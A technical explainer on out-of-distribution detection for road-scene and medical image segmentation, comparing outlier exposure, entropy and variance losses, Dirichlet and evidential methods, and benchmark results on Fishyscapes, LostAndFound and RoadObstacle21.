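The sofa replaces the pixels at its position in the street image. It can go anywhere, including on the road or in front of a house. The network predicts class probabilities for the whole picture. The engineer computes the normal loss on the remaining street pixels, using their correct labels, and the outlier loss on the sofa pixels, which have no correct label among the 19 classes. The engineer then updates the network to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses, and repeats the process with a new street image and a new object.

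Pasting an object into an image leaves traces, such as a sharp outline or a change in lighting, and a network could learn to detect those instead of the object. To check for this, Bevandić and colleagues moved objects from one Cityscapes image to another, so that only the borders of the pasted objects were unfamiliar. None of their four detectors picked out the moved objects accurately, but one seemed to react to the borders.

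### Maximising entropy

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, wrote the best-known outlier loss for road scenes. (Chan later led the work on the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark.) They did not cut out objects. Instead they mixed whole COCO photographs into the training data, 297 for every 2,975 street images, and retrained a finished network for only four passes through the street images. With C classes, the loss is:

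**L = (1 − λ) × mean of [−log p(correct class)] + λ × mean of [−(1/C) Σ log p(class)]**

The first mean is over the familiar pixels, the second is over the outliers, and the sum is over all C classes. They set λ to 0.9 for their main network, so the outlier term has nine times the weight of the normal one.

With two classes and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the outlier term is 1.52 (using natural logarithms). It falls to its minimum of 0.69 when both probabilities are 0.5, which is also where entropy is highest. Chan and colleagues therefore describe minimising this term as equivalent to maximising entropy. During training, however, the outlier term corrects confident errors most strongly, while maximising entropy directly would barely change them. The outlier term's gradient with respect to each logit is p − 1/C, which is 0.45 for a class at 0.95 and 0.499 for a class at 0.999. The corresponding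 gradients for entropy have magnitudes of 0.14 and 0.007.

The outlier term equals the average loss from labelling each outlier pixel at random, with all classes equally likely. Minimising it therefore trains the network to assign equal probability to every class on outlier objects such as sofas.

### What exposure does to variance

The table gives a hypothetical example of four networks with only two classes, car and wall. It shows a sofa pixel on which the networks disagree, a sofa pixel on which they all make the same error with high confidence, and the outcome for either pixel if training succeeds completely.

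| Case | Probability of car | Epistemic variance | Average entropy of one network (bits) | Predictive entropy of all four (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, networks disagree | 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.2025 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Before, networks agree | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| After exposure | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Exposure makes the networks agree where they previously disagreed. Epistemic variance drops from 0.2025 to 0, so a variance detector that would have found the sofa now misses it. An entropy detector based on one network improves greatly, because the entropy rises from 0.29 bits to the maximum of 1. An entropy detector that averages all four networks gives the same result as before, because their contradictory answers already averaged to 0.5.

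Before exposure, no measure in the table would have detected the sofa where the networks agreed on "car". After exposure, both kinds of entropy detector can detect it, but the variance stays at 0. Exposure can therefore correct a confident error that the networks share, which sampling more networks cannot do, but the variance does not reflect the correction.

In practice, training would not bring the networks' outputs to exactly 0.5. If they ended at 0.55, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.45, the variance would be 0.0025. The variance at the edge of a signpost, where the networks disagree, would still be nearly 0.25. A variance detector would therefore give the signpost's edge a much higher out-of-distribution score than the sofa.

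Shoeb and colleagues describe this in their 2025 survey as a shift from epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty. Before exposure, the networks lack information about sofas, and their predictions depend on chance differences in training. Afterwards, sofas are part of the training data, and the target is to spread the probability evenly. The remaining uncertainty is about the label, and every network shares it. Shoeb and colleagues conclude that softmax entropy and predictive entropy become more reliable after exposure. They also ask whether the outliers still count as OOD once a network has trained on them, and whether too much exposure could make familiar and unfamiliar pixels harder to tell apart. They do not measure the shift. The lottery interpretation of the loss supports their account for the outliers used in training. On an object unlike any of those outliers, some networks might spread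 their probability and others might not, so some disagreement could remain.

Entropy is also high at ordinary boundaries, and with two classes the network's output for the sofa after exposure is the same as its output for the kerb at pixel A. More classes reduce this problem. With 19 classes, an even spread has an entropy of 4.25 bits, while a tie between road and pavement has only 1 bit, or 24% of the maximum. The results of Chan and colleagues are consistent with this. Treating every pixel above 30% of the maximum entropy as unknown hardly affected segmentation of the known classes, but reducing the threshold to 20% lowered the retrained network's mIoU by 3 points. A medical network with two classes has no such gap, because a tie between two classes is an even spread.

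### An outlier class or an added module

A different solution is to give the network an extra output class for outliers. With Cityscapes this is the twentieth class. Pasted pixels are labelled with it, and the normal loss applies to every pixel. The detector uses the probability of the outlier class as its score. If four networks all give that class a probability of 0.98 on a sofa, variance and entropy are both close to zero, so a detector that used either one alone would miss the sofa even though the networks classified it correctly.

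The choice of outliers also matters. In the 2021 benchmark, the detector with an extra class did worse than softmax confidence on RoadObstacle21. It had learned from the regions that Cityscapes leaves unlabelled, which Chan and colleagues found too uniform and too specific to the dataset. UNO, which uses a dedicated part of a transformer network to learn unknown objects from outlier data, reached an AP of 93.2% on RoadObstacle21, although its network is also newer and much larger.

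Both of these approaches change the segmentation network, whereas Liu and colleagues freeze it and train a small additional module. The module computes a correction from the backbone's features and adds it to the features that enter the final classification layers. The network therefore produces two sets of logits for each image. The uncorrected logits give the original network's segmentation, and the corrected ones give the OOD score.

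Their score is the energy, E = −log Σ exp(logit), summed over the known classes. Logits of 5 and 1 give an energy of −5.02, while logits of −2 and −3 give 1.69, so high energy means that no class has a large logit. On pasted pixels, the loss equals −E when the energy is negative and zero otherwise, which pushes the logits down until the energy reaches zero. On street pixels, a second loss keeps the corrected predictions close to the original ones. A third, contrastive loss pulls the features of familiar pixels towards one another, does the same for outliers, and pushes the two groups apart. It uses both pasted objects and whole COCO photographs so that the street background matters less.

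On the hidden test images of RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21, this method had APs of 83.5% and 85.9%, about the same as maximised entropy. It gave fewer false alarms, with FPR95s of 11.7% and 0.6%, compared with 15.0% and 0.75% for maximised entropy. The contrastive loss helped a lot on some images, raising AP from 76.4% to 88.6% on RoadAnomaly21's validation set, though that set has only ten images.

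Freezing the network also preserves the variance between networks. An engineer could attach a module to each of four networks and still compare their original outputs, which remain 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05 on the sofa. The energy and the variance would then be two separate signs that an input is out-of-distribution. Retraining the networks to output 0.5 removes the variance signal, unless another loss acts directly on their disagreement.

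### How much detection improves

In the 2021 benchmark, maximised entropy reached APs of about 85% on both test sets, far above softmax confidence on the same type of network trained without outliers. According to Shoeb and colleagues, the benchmark entry also used a filter for false alarms, which may explain part of the difference.

Comparing results on a single network without that filter better isolates the effect of exposure. All results in the table use softmax entropy as the score. Chan and colleagues retrained DeepLabV3+ and DualGCN, which are convolutional networks. Shoeb and colleagues ran the other test on DINOv2, a large encoder trained on unlabeled images. The two teams used slightly different versions of LostAndFound.

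| Network | Test images | AP without outliers (%) | AP with outliers (%) | Change in mIoU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | LostAndFound | 46 | 76 | −1 |
| DeepLabV3+ | Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 28 | 81 | −1 |
| DualGCN | LostAndFound | 36 | 51 | −4 |
| DualGCN | Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 7 | 38 | −4 |
| DINOv2 | RoadObstacle21 | 42.73 | 81.51 | about −2 |
| DINOv2 | LostAndFound | 36.87 | 85.42 | about −2 |

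The gains are large in every row, and false alarms also fall. With DINOv2, FPR95 dropped from 4.3% to 1.0% on RoadObstacle21 and from 14.9% to 1.2% on LostAndFound. The survey prints the same baseline of 42.73% for a different score, the largest logit, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. The two scores differ widely on LostAndFound, so the result there is more reliable.

Chan and colleagues also ran Monte Carlo dropout on DeepLabV3+, a combination the 2021 benchmark did not include. On LostAndFound, dropout had an AP of 55%, compared with 46% for a single network's entropy and 27% for its softmax confidence. On the pasted objects, dropout had 26%, slightly below entropy's 28%. This strengthens the suspicion that the benchmark's very poor dropout results were partly due to the older network. Exposure still did far better than dropout on both sets, and it needs only one pass per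 image.

The headline result of the same work is less impressive for exposure than it looks. Chan and colleagues counted detected objects as well as pixels, and report 52% fewer errors than the best baseline. That figure includes the filter, a logistic regression that looks at each flagged region's size, shape and uncertainty and decides whether it is a false alarm. The counts, all from LostAndFound, separate the two contributions:

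| Method | False alarms | Missed objects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone, best threshold | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
| Entropy with filter | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Entropy with filter and outlier training | 290 | 308 | 598 |

The filter accounts for most of the improvement. A low threshold finds the extra objects, and the filter makes that threshold usable by removing thousands of false alarms. At the same threshold, outlier training removed another 122 false alarms but caused six more objects to be missed. The filter was trained on labelled regions of the LostAndFound test set, with one region held out at a time. To build such a filter, a developer would need labelled examples of false alarms and real obstacles from similar roads.

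A good score on one benchmark also does not guarantee a good score on another. Maximised entropy had an AP of only 30.0% on the hidden Fishyscapes photographs of real objects. How well the gains transfer depends on how closely the training outliers resemble what a car will encounter on the road.

### The cost in accuracy

Retraining with outliers makes the network slightly worse at its main task. In the table, mIoU falls by 1 to 4 points, and it falls most for the weaker network. On the Cityscapes test images, Liu and colleagues measured a drop of 0.95 points for maximised entropy and 1.27 points for PEBAL, a method that trains on pasted objects with an energy loss. In their account, retraining shifts the boundaries between known classes, so the network can mislabel pixels from less common classes, such as fence or pavement, as road.

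The loss of one or two points applies to every image, while the benefit of finding many more obstacles is limited to the rare images that contain unknown objects. Shoeb and colleagues call this trade-off highly undesirable in many practical settings. An average over 19 classes also doesn't show which classes the errors affect, and mislabelling a pavement as road matters more for driving than mislabelling a wall as a building.

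Freezing the segmentation network avoids the loss in accuracy but adds parameters. Liu and colleagues train a module with about 31 million parameters, compared with about 137 million for retraining the whole segmentation network. The survey describes a similar external module, UEM, which also left the original segmentation unchanged and had an AP of 94.4% on RoadObstacle21, so avoiding the loss in accuracy does not require weaker detection.

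### Generated outliers and medical scans

Engineers can also make outliers artificially. Hendrycks and colleagues tried distorting images with noise, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Earlier work that they cite used a more careful method, training a second network to generate images close to the boundary between the known classes, where a classifier is most likely to make mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that real, varied photographs worked better than these synthetic outliers.

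Medical teams often lack that option. No medical counterpart to COCO has thousands of outlined objects that could plausibly appear in a heart scan, and pasting in everyday objects would teach a network little about scanners or disease. In *Training Auxiliary Prototypical Classifiers for Explainable Anomaly Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, Cho, Park and Choo make outliers from the training scans themselves by turning a scan upside down, shuffling or swapping parts of it, changing its contrast or bending its anatomy.

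Their detector uses distances between feature vectors instead of entropy. A small added classifier stores a typical feature vector, or centre, for each class, such as the left ventricle or the background, and measures how far the features at each location in the scan are from the nearest centre. Training pulls the features of familiar locations towards the centre of their own class and pushes those of altered scans away from all the centres. The scan's OOD score is the sum of the distances, and a doctor can use the map of distances to see which regions raised it.

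The researchers trained on heart or prostate MR scans and tested on twelve combinations of familiar and unfamiliar data. Unlike the road networks, theirs lost no accuracy, and the average Dice score rose by at most 0.002. Their method's AUROC averaged 0.94 over the twelve tests, compared with 0.87 for an ensemble and 0.84 for dropout. All the methods easily recognised scans of the wrong organ, but they differed when only the scanner or the hospital changed. For a network trained on hearts from one manufacturer's scanners, the new method separated scans from two other manufacturers with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.61 for the ensemble. For another manufacturer, its AUROC was only 0.60, and the ensemble was at chance.

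It is unclear how much of this comes from the altered scans. Cho and colleagues also tested an older detector, FCDD, that trains on auxiliary outliers but measures distance from a single centre for all classes. Its average AUROC was 0.88, hardly better than that of the ensemble, which was trained without outliers. Keeping a separate centre for each class evidently mattered at least as much as training on outliers.

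The comparison also provides little evidence about variance. Cho and colleagues scored dropout and the ensemble by entropy, averaged over the pixels labelled as organ. This score includes all the uncertainty at ambiguous boundaries and doesn't measure disagreement between predictions separately. They reported Dice scores only for familiar scans, so it is unclear whether the scans from other manufacturers were segmented badly or were merely different.

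### Detectors with and without outliers in 2026

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) compares many road-anomaly detectors, including RbA ("rejected by all"), which appears both with and without outlier training. RbA builds on Mask2Former, a transformer network that proposes regions and assigns a class to each, and it flags pixels that match no known class. The first three rows below come from this comparison, and the last from the 2025 survey. RoadAnomaly is an older set of 60 images from the web.

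| Test images | AP without outliers (%) | AP with outliers (%) | FPR95 without outliers (%) | FPR95 with outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, real objects | 61.0 | 70.8 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 59.1 | 75.5 | 17.7 | 3.5 |
| RoadAnomaly | 78.5 | 85.4 | 11.8 | 6.9 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 87.9 | 95.1 | 3.3 | 0.1 |

Outlier exposure raises RbA's AP by 7 to 16 points across the four sets, whereas it raised the AP of the DINOv2 network's softmax entropy by 39 and 49 points. RbA starts from a much better score, so it has less to gain. Shoeb and colleagues found that the outlier training lowered RbA's mIoU by 2.5 points.

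Yan and Elger's own detector needs no retraining. It fills in the outline of the road region predicted by Mask2Former and finds gaps that the network did not label as road. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, then compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If none fits well, the gap counts as an unknown object. On the real objects in Fishyscapes, the detector reached an AP of 67.4%, or 75.0% with added descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road". The best detector trained with outliers reached 70.8%. On RoadAnomaly, Yan and Elger's detector reached 75.6%, below the 85.4% of RbA trained with outliers.

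The ranking is uncertain because the validation sets have at most 100 images each and the detectors use different networks. Even a year earlier, outlier exposure was not essential. PixOOD, which compares DINOv2 features with those of the known classes, was not trained on outliers but had the highest AP (85.1%) of any published detector in the survey's LostAndFound table. In the RoadObstacle21 table, however, the six best detectors all used outliers.

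"Without outliers" is also a loose description. Yan and Elger's method reuses four Mask2Former outputs that earlier researchers chose after seeing that they responded to anomalies. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, many of which must show possible outliers such as sofas, dogs and cardboard boxes.

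## Using auxiliary data to train the variance itself

Outlier exposure can train every network in an ensemble to give a sofa the same split prediction, half car and half wall. Because the networks agree, the variance is low and a variance detector misses the sofa. The alternative is to train with a loss on the variance itself that keeps it low on familiar pixels and raises it on outliers. The variance can be computed across several networks or, as in evidential deep learning, from a distribution that one network outputs.

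### Dirichlet prior networks

Malinin and Gales proposed the Dirichlet prior network in 2018 for image classification, and Blum and colleagues adapted it to segmentation for Fishyscapes. The exponential of each logit gives the parameter α of one class, and S is again the sum of the α values. The loss is:

**L = KL(sharp target ‖ prediction) on familiar pixels + KL(flat target ‖ prediction) on outliers + cross-entropy**

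KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the sharp target, the α values sum to 100, and most of that total belongs to the correct class. In the flat target, every α is 1, so all probability vectors are equally likely. The cross-entropy term is the standard classification loss.

S acts like a sample size. A proportion estimated from 100 observations is much more precise than one estimated from two, and the variance m(1 − m)/(S + 1) likewise shrinks as S grows. For two classes with an expected probability of 0.5 each, the variance is 0.083 at S = 2 and 0.0025 at S = 100. With the 19 Cityscapes classes, the summed variance is 0.047 for both the flat target and a pixel without evidence. At S = 100, the sum cannot exceed 0.0094, whatever the class probabilities.

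The loss handles familiar pixels with ambiguous labels poorly. Suppose annotators label identical-looking kerb pixels "road" half the time and "pavement" the other half. Each label sets a sharp target, but no single Dirichlet distribution matches both. The best compromise puts most of the probability at the two extremes, much like a set of networks whose predictions conflict. The table gives the values that minimise the KL terms for two classes.

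| Pixel | α for road and pavement | Variance | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmac, always labelled road | 99, 1 | 0.0001 | −3.6 |
| Kerb, labelled each way half the time | 0.21, 0.21 | 0.176 | −1.9 |
| Outlier | 1, 1 | 0.083 | 0 |

Variance would rank the kerb as more anomalous than the outlier. Differential entropy, which extends entropy to continuous distributions, ranks the outlier higher because it is greatest for a flat distribution. Blum and colleagues used differential entropy as their score, so their test does not show how well the variance of the same network would have done.

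Their outliers were the pixels that Cityscapes leaves unlabelled. They also used these pixels to train one network by maximising entropy and another by adding an outlier class, so the first three rows below compare three losses on the same auxiliary data. Each cell gives AP in per cent, with FPR95 in brackets.

| Training | Real objects on roads | Pasted objects | Cityscapes mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
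| Maximised entropy | 1.7 (30.6) | 27.5 (23.6) | 79.0 |
| Extra outlier class | 10.3 (22.1) | 45.0 (19.4) | 70.4 |
| Dirichlet prior network | 34.3 (47.4) | 31.3 (84.6) | 70.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, no outliers | 9.8 (38.5) | 48.7 (15.5) | 73.8 |

In the benchmark, the Dirichlet network had the highest AP of any detector on the real photographs, but its FPR95 there was worse than dropout's. On the pasted objects, at the threshold that caught 95% of the unknown pixels, it also flagged 84.6% of the ordinary ones.

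AP and FPR95 can diverge like this because they depend on different parts of the ranking. Suppose there are 1,000 object pixels among 39,000 ordinary ones, roughly the proportions of the pasted set, and a detector ranks 250 of the object pixels above everything else and scatters the other 750 at random among the ordinary pixels. Its AP is about 29%, since precision is perfect for the first quarter of the recall. But catching 950 object pixels requires a threshold low enough to include 700 of the scattered ones, which also flags 93% of the ordinary pixels. A detector that compared features with their nearest neighbours in the training set showed the opposite pattern on the real objects, with an AP of only 3.5% but an FPR95 of 30.0%.

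Blum and colleagues think the network did well on the real photographs because it distinguished objects from streets that merely looked unfamiliar. But the network was hard to train. They had to cut the weight of both KL terms to a tenth and start from the weights of an ordinary network, and a variant of the loss never converged. It also segmented less accurately, with an mIoU of 70.5% against 80.3% for the ordinary network. They did not train a Dirichlet network without outliers, so this test doesn't show how much the auxiliary pixels contributed.

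### Ranking and calibration

AP, AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a detector ranks OOD pixels above familiar ones. They don't measure calibration, which is how closely stated uncertainty matches the observed error rate.

Good ranking doesn't imply good calibration, or the reverse. Dividing every variance by ten doesn't change their ranking but makes the stated uncertainty far too low. A detector that assigns the average error rate to every pixel is perfectly calibrated overall, but it can't distinguish a stump from tarmac because it gives both the same score.

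A softmax network with 19 classes cannot be calibrated on unknown objects, because its largest class probability is at least 1/19, or 5.3%, while none of its labels are correct. A calibrated probability would have to refer to something else, such as whether a pixel is OOD. The Fishyscapes test of the Dirichlet network measured only how well its scores ranked pixels, not whether they were calibrated.

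### Ensembles that learn to disagree

With an ensemble, an engineer can reward disagreement directly. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, used a loss of this form:

**L = mean loss on labelled data − w × mean variance on auxiliary inputs**

The weight w sets how strongly training rewards disagreement between the networks. Fitting the labelled data keeps their predictions similar where the answer is known, while the reward makes them differ elsewhere. The basic method draws its auxiliary inputs at random from the whole input space, so it doesn't require guessing what unknown inputs look like. Jain and colleagues tested the method mainly on regression, including protein–DNA binding and estimating age from photographs. They reported better predictions and better-calibrated uncertainty on OOD examples, with no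 loss on familiar ones.

Rewarding variance is less effective in a classifier that is already confident. Suppose four networks classify a sofa as "car" with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97, and "wall" is the only other class. The gradient of their variance with respect to any network's logit is at most 0.00015 in size, while the gradient of the outlier exposure loss would be about 0.48. The variance gradient is so small because the networks nearly agree and the softmax is almost flat near a probability of 1, a limit that regression outputs don't have. A variance reward therefore does little to correct a confident error that all the networks share, at least early in training.

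*Semi-supervised Novelty Detection using Ensembles with Regularized Disagreement* (Tifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) avoids this problem by giving each network its own arbitrary label for an entire unlabelled set. One network learns that everything in the set is a car and another that everything is a wall, so the normal classification loss, with its strong gradients, makes them disagree. The set also contains familiar images, on which the networks should still agree. The correctly labelled training images counteract the arbitrary labels on these familiar images, but not on unfamiliar ones such as the sofas. The networks therefore disagree on the unfamiliar images first, and training stops before they learn the wrong labels for the familiar ones.

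In image classification, including medical images, training the variance on unlabelled data detected new classes better than earlier methods that also used unlabelled data. This is evidence that the variance ranks inputs from new classes above those from known ones, but the result depends on the unlabelled set containing the new classes.

Neither study tested segmentation, where both methods would face problems. Random inputs look nothing like a street with a box on it. Unlabelled street images are realistic but consist almost entirely of familiar pixels. If they contained obstacles in the same proportion as RoadObstacle21, more than 99% of the arbitrary labels would fall on familiar pixels, so training would have to stop at just the right moment. Pasted objects would avoid this problem, because the engineer knows which pixels they cover and can apply the conflicting labels only there.

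### Noise as the auxiliary data

Perturbed training inputs can also take the place of collected outliers. In *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) add random noise to each training input and include a KL term that pulls the prediction for the noisy copy towards a wide distribution. The normal loss still fits the clean inputs. Noisy copies that land among the training data have little effect because the clean data outweigh them. Those that land just outside train the network to be uncertain there, and they hope it stays uncertain further away.

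The tests covered toy regression problems and a large set of flight delays, where the method improved the log-likelihood of the true delays. Log-likelihood depends on both the calibration of the variance and the accuracy of the predictions, so this result alone does not show how much of the improvement came from better calibration.

A flight record has only a few numerical features, so adding noise to existing records can produce points across most of the surrounding space. Adding noise to a street photograph makes it grainy but doesn't produce a new object such as a tree stump.

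### Fitting a variance to a frozen network

Other perturbations can work better when a separate network learns the variance. In *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, Bramlage and Curio (2025) freeze a network that estimates the depth of each pixel in indoor photographs. They then train a second network on about 3,000 images, a tenth of the original training data. It receives both the photograph and the predicted depth map, and outputs a variance σ² for each pixel. Its loss, for a depth error e, is:

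**L = e²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²**

The error term penalizes a variance that is too small, and the logarithm penalizes one that is too large. With an error of 2, the loss is 2.00 at σ² = 1, 1.19 at σ² = 4 and 1.51 at σ² = 16. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so over many similar pixels the best output is their mean squared error. This variance is a prediction of error rather than a measure of disagreement between networks.

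If the second network trains only on familiar images, it encounters few large errors and learns little about failure. Without augmentation, it separated mirrored photographs from the originals with an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.97 for an ensemble of five. Blurring some of its training images and changing their colours improved the result considerably. In another experiment, Bramlage and Curio added mirrored images to the training data and tested on street scenes. AUROC rose from about 0.6 to 0.99, the clearest gain from auxiliary data among these methods. Telling streets from rooms is an easy test, though, and passing it is little evidence that a method can find a small box in a street.

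The study also measured calibration error, which compares how often the true depth falls within a stated range with how often it should. On familiar test images, the error was 0.00 for the new method, 0.01 for the ensemble and 0.12 for an earlier method that takes only the depth map as input. The study doesn't report this error for unfamiliar images, so the evidence supports calibration only on familiar scenes, though it does support ranking on unfamiliar ones.

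In one experiment, Bramlage and Curio increased the second network's training set from 10% to 100% of the original data. Calibration improved, meaning that the variance matched the size of the errors more closely, but the variance ranked the errors less accurately.

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a variance on top of a frozen DeepLabV3+ segmentation network. They keep the module that Liu and colleagues trained on pasted COCO objects and add a second one. For each pixel, the new module outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, the two-class version of the Dirichlet, over the probability that the pixel is familiar. One part of the loss compares the variance of this distribution with a target of 1 on the pasted objects and 0 elsewhere.

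The variance can never reach that target because both parameters are always greater than 1, which keeps it below 1/12, or about 0.083. The loss still pushes the variance in the right direction, but the resulting variance is not an error rate, and the study tests only ranking. Like Blum and colleagues, Kim and colleagues use differential entropy as the final score.

| Test images | AP before (%) | AP after (%) | FPR95 before (%) | FPR95 after (%) |
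|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | 92.46 | 93.77 | 0.85 | 1.03 |
| Fishyscapes, real objects | 70.61 | 71.28 | 4.76 | 3.53 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 88.55 | 89.48 | 7.18 | 6.87 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 96.91 | 96.29 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RoadAnomaly | 71.60 | 75.49 | 17.74 | 18.49 |

The "Before" results are from Liu and colleagues' method, which already uses the same outliers, so the table shows the effect of adding the Beta distribution, not the effect of the auxiliary data. AP fell on one of the five datasets and FPR95 rose on three, although Kim and colleagues call the improvement consistent.

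### Uncertainty about the outlier set

Pasted COCO objects only approximate the objects found on real roads, and a detector trained on them can become overconfident. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to account for this uncertainty during training. They freeze DINOv2 and train a small classifier on its features to distinguish familiar Cityscapes pixels from pasted outlier pixels. If a classifier is trained on equal numbers of both, its probability of "outlier" divided by its probability of "familiar" equals the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a feature is among outliers than among familiar pixels.

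An ordinary classifier extrapolates, so it can give an extreme ratio for a feature unlike anything in either set. The evidential version outputs separate evidence for "familiar" and "outlier", and each α is again the evidence plus 1. The loss rewards evidence for the correct label and penalises evidence for the wrong one. The score is the outlier α divided by the familiar α. With 99 units of evidence for "familiar" and none for "outlier", the score is 0.01. With no evidence for either, it is 1, so an object unlike anything in either set still ranks far above familiar tarmac.

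But the score discards the amount of evidence. Forty-nine units of evidence on each side also give a ratio of 1, even though the classifier was trained on many such pixels and they were ambiguous. The uncertainty affects the result only by changing what the network learns in training.

Training the same classifier with the evidential loss instead of ordinary cross-entropy raised mean AP over five test sets from 87.4% to 90.9% and lowered mean FPR95 from 4.4% to 2.5%. The gain was largest on LostAndFound, where AP rose from 73.7% to 80.9% and FPR95 fell from 6.6% to 1.2%. Hölle and colleagues point out that the boxes and pallets in this set differ a lot from COCO objects, and uncertainty about the outliers ought to help in such cases. Both versions train on the outliers and need them to work, so the comparison isolates the benefit of the evidential loss.

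The claim that the method has the lowest average FPR95 of all the detectors compared is doubtful. The paper lists an average of 3.52% for UNO, but UNO's four printed results average 2.40%. The new method averages 2.83% on the same four sets, although UNO had more varied training data.

These results measure how well the ratio ranks pixels, and the ratio is not a calibrated probability for a real road. A ratio of 100 means a 99% chance of an outlier if half of all pixels are outliers, but only about 23% if obstacles are as rare as in RoadObstacle21. Changing the proportion of outliers does not change the order of the scores, so Hölle and colleagues can leave this adjustment to the choice of threshold.

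### Learning from unlabelled driving images

A car with a camera can collect thousands of images that nobody has sorted or labelled. They show familiar objects, unknown objects and known classes that look unfamiliar, often in the same picture. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) uses such images to train a network to identify where it is likely to be wrong.

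The method makes two versions of each image by cropping it and changing its colours, then segments both. If a pixel gets the same class in both versions, the method treats the label as probably correct. The network also measures how similar each pixel's features are to the typical features, or prototype, of every known class. If 800 of 1,000 pixels get consistent labels, the method sets a similarity threshold that marks the 200 pixels least similar to any prototype as uncertain. Training makes the labels of the other 800 more consistent, which draws their features towards the prototypes and away from those of the uncertain pixels. Further loss terms spread the features out, because the network could otherwise achieve perfect consistency by giving every pixel the same class.

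The labelled images came from Cityscapes and the unlabelled ones from London, the New Forest in southern England and the Scottish Highlands. The team trained a separate network for each region and tested it on labelled images from the same region. The table shows the AUROC for telling correctly labelled pixels from wrongly labelled ones.

| Method | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
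| Same method, with Cityscapes in place of the unlabelled images | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.669 |
| With unlabelled images from the region | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.725 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.551 | 0.612 | 0.532 |

The unlabelled images raised AUROC by about 0.10 in each region. In Scotland, which looks least like Cityscapes, training first on the London images raised it further, to 0.859. The network needs only one pass and processed 183 images per second on the team's graphics card, compared with 20 for dropout.

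The score is a distance from prototypes rather than a variance, but in training, disagreement between the predictions for the two versions of the image replaces disagreement between networks. It can fail in the same way, because if the network labels a stump "road" in both versions, training makes it more confident in that label.

The threshold has some connection to calibration, because it ties the share of pixels marked uncertain to an estimated error rate. It worked almost as well as a threshold chosen with 20 labelled images from the region, which saves the developer some labelling. Williams and colleagues did not check whether the estimated error rate matched the true one, so they demonstrated ranking and a usable threshold, but not calibration.

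Unlabelled images add less when the starting network is stronger. *Masked γ-SSL* (Williams, Gadd and colleagues, 2024) started from DINOv2 and compared predictions for whole images with predictions for images with half their patches hidden. The score was the largest softmax probability. This time the metric was the area under the precision-recall curve for finding correctly labelled pixels.

| Method, all starting from DINOv2 | London | New Forest | Scotland |
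|---|---|---|---|
| One network, Cityscapes only | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.861 |
| One network, Cityscapes only, encoder frozen | 0.958 | 0.968 | 0.931 |
| Ensemble of five, Cityscapes only | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.933 |
| One network, with unlabelled images from the region | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.960 |

Unlabelled images still gave the best result in every region. But freezing DINOv2's weights, which requires no extra data, achieved 46% to 71% of the same gain, and an ordinary ensemble scored within 0.03 of the best result in each region.

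## Whether surrogate outliers represent the real unknown

The unlabelled images from the Scottish Highlands showed the kind of road on which the network would later run. A sofa cut from a COCO photograph and pasted into a Cityscapes street is much less like anything a car is likely to encounter. Engineers still use such objects to train detectors (as auxiliary outliers) and to test them (in surrogate test sets). Both uses assume that a score which separates familiar data from these outliers will also separate it from the unknown objects encountered in use.

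Surrogate outliers don't have to look like the real unknown objects to be useful, as long as both receive similar scores. A house-number classifier learned to detect emojis even though the only outliers it saw in training were natural photographs. But nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a network wasn't trained on, so success with one set of outliers is limited evidence that the method will work on another.

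### Telling dataset A from dataset B

A detector that does well on one set of unfamiliar images may be able to separate familiar images from everything else, or only from that set. Blum and colleagues designed Fishyscapes around this problem. The detector that Bevandić and colleagues trained to tell Cityscapes from ImageNet had learned something close to the distinction between those two datasets, since it also flagged 94% of the pixels in another collection of road scenes.

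Their first remedy was to hide most of the test data. They published 30 images with pasted objects and 100 with real ones, and withheld another 1,000 and 275, respectively. The published pasted objects differ from the hidden ones, so developers cannot learn the test objects from them. The second remedy was a test set that changes every three months, with new objects from recently uploaded web images. Developers submit a program instead of its predictions, so the team can run it on objects that were not online when the developers finished it. The team also adds artificial fog to some backgrounds so that a program cannot find the pasted object by subtracting the public Cityscapes original from the test image.

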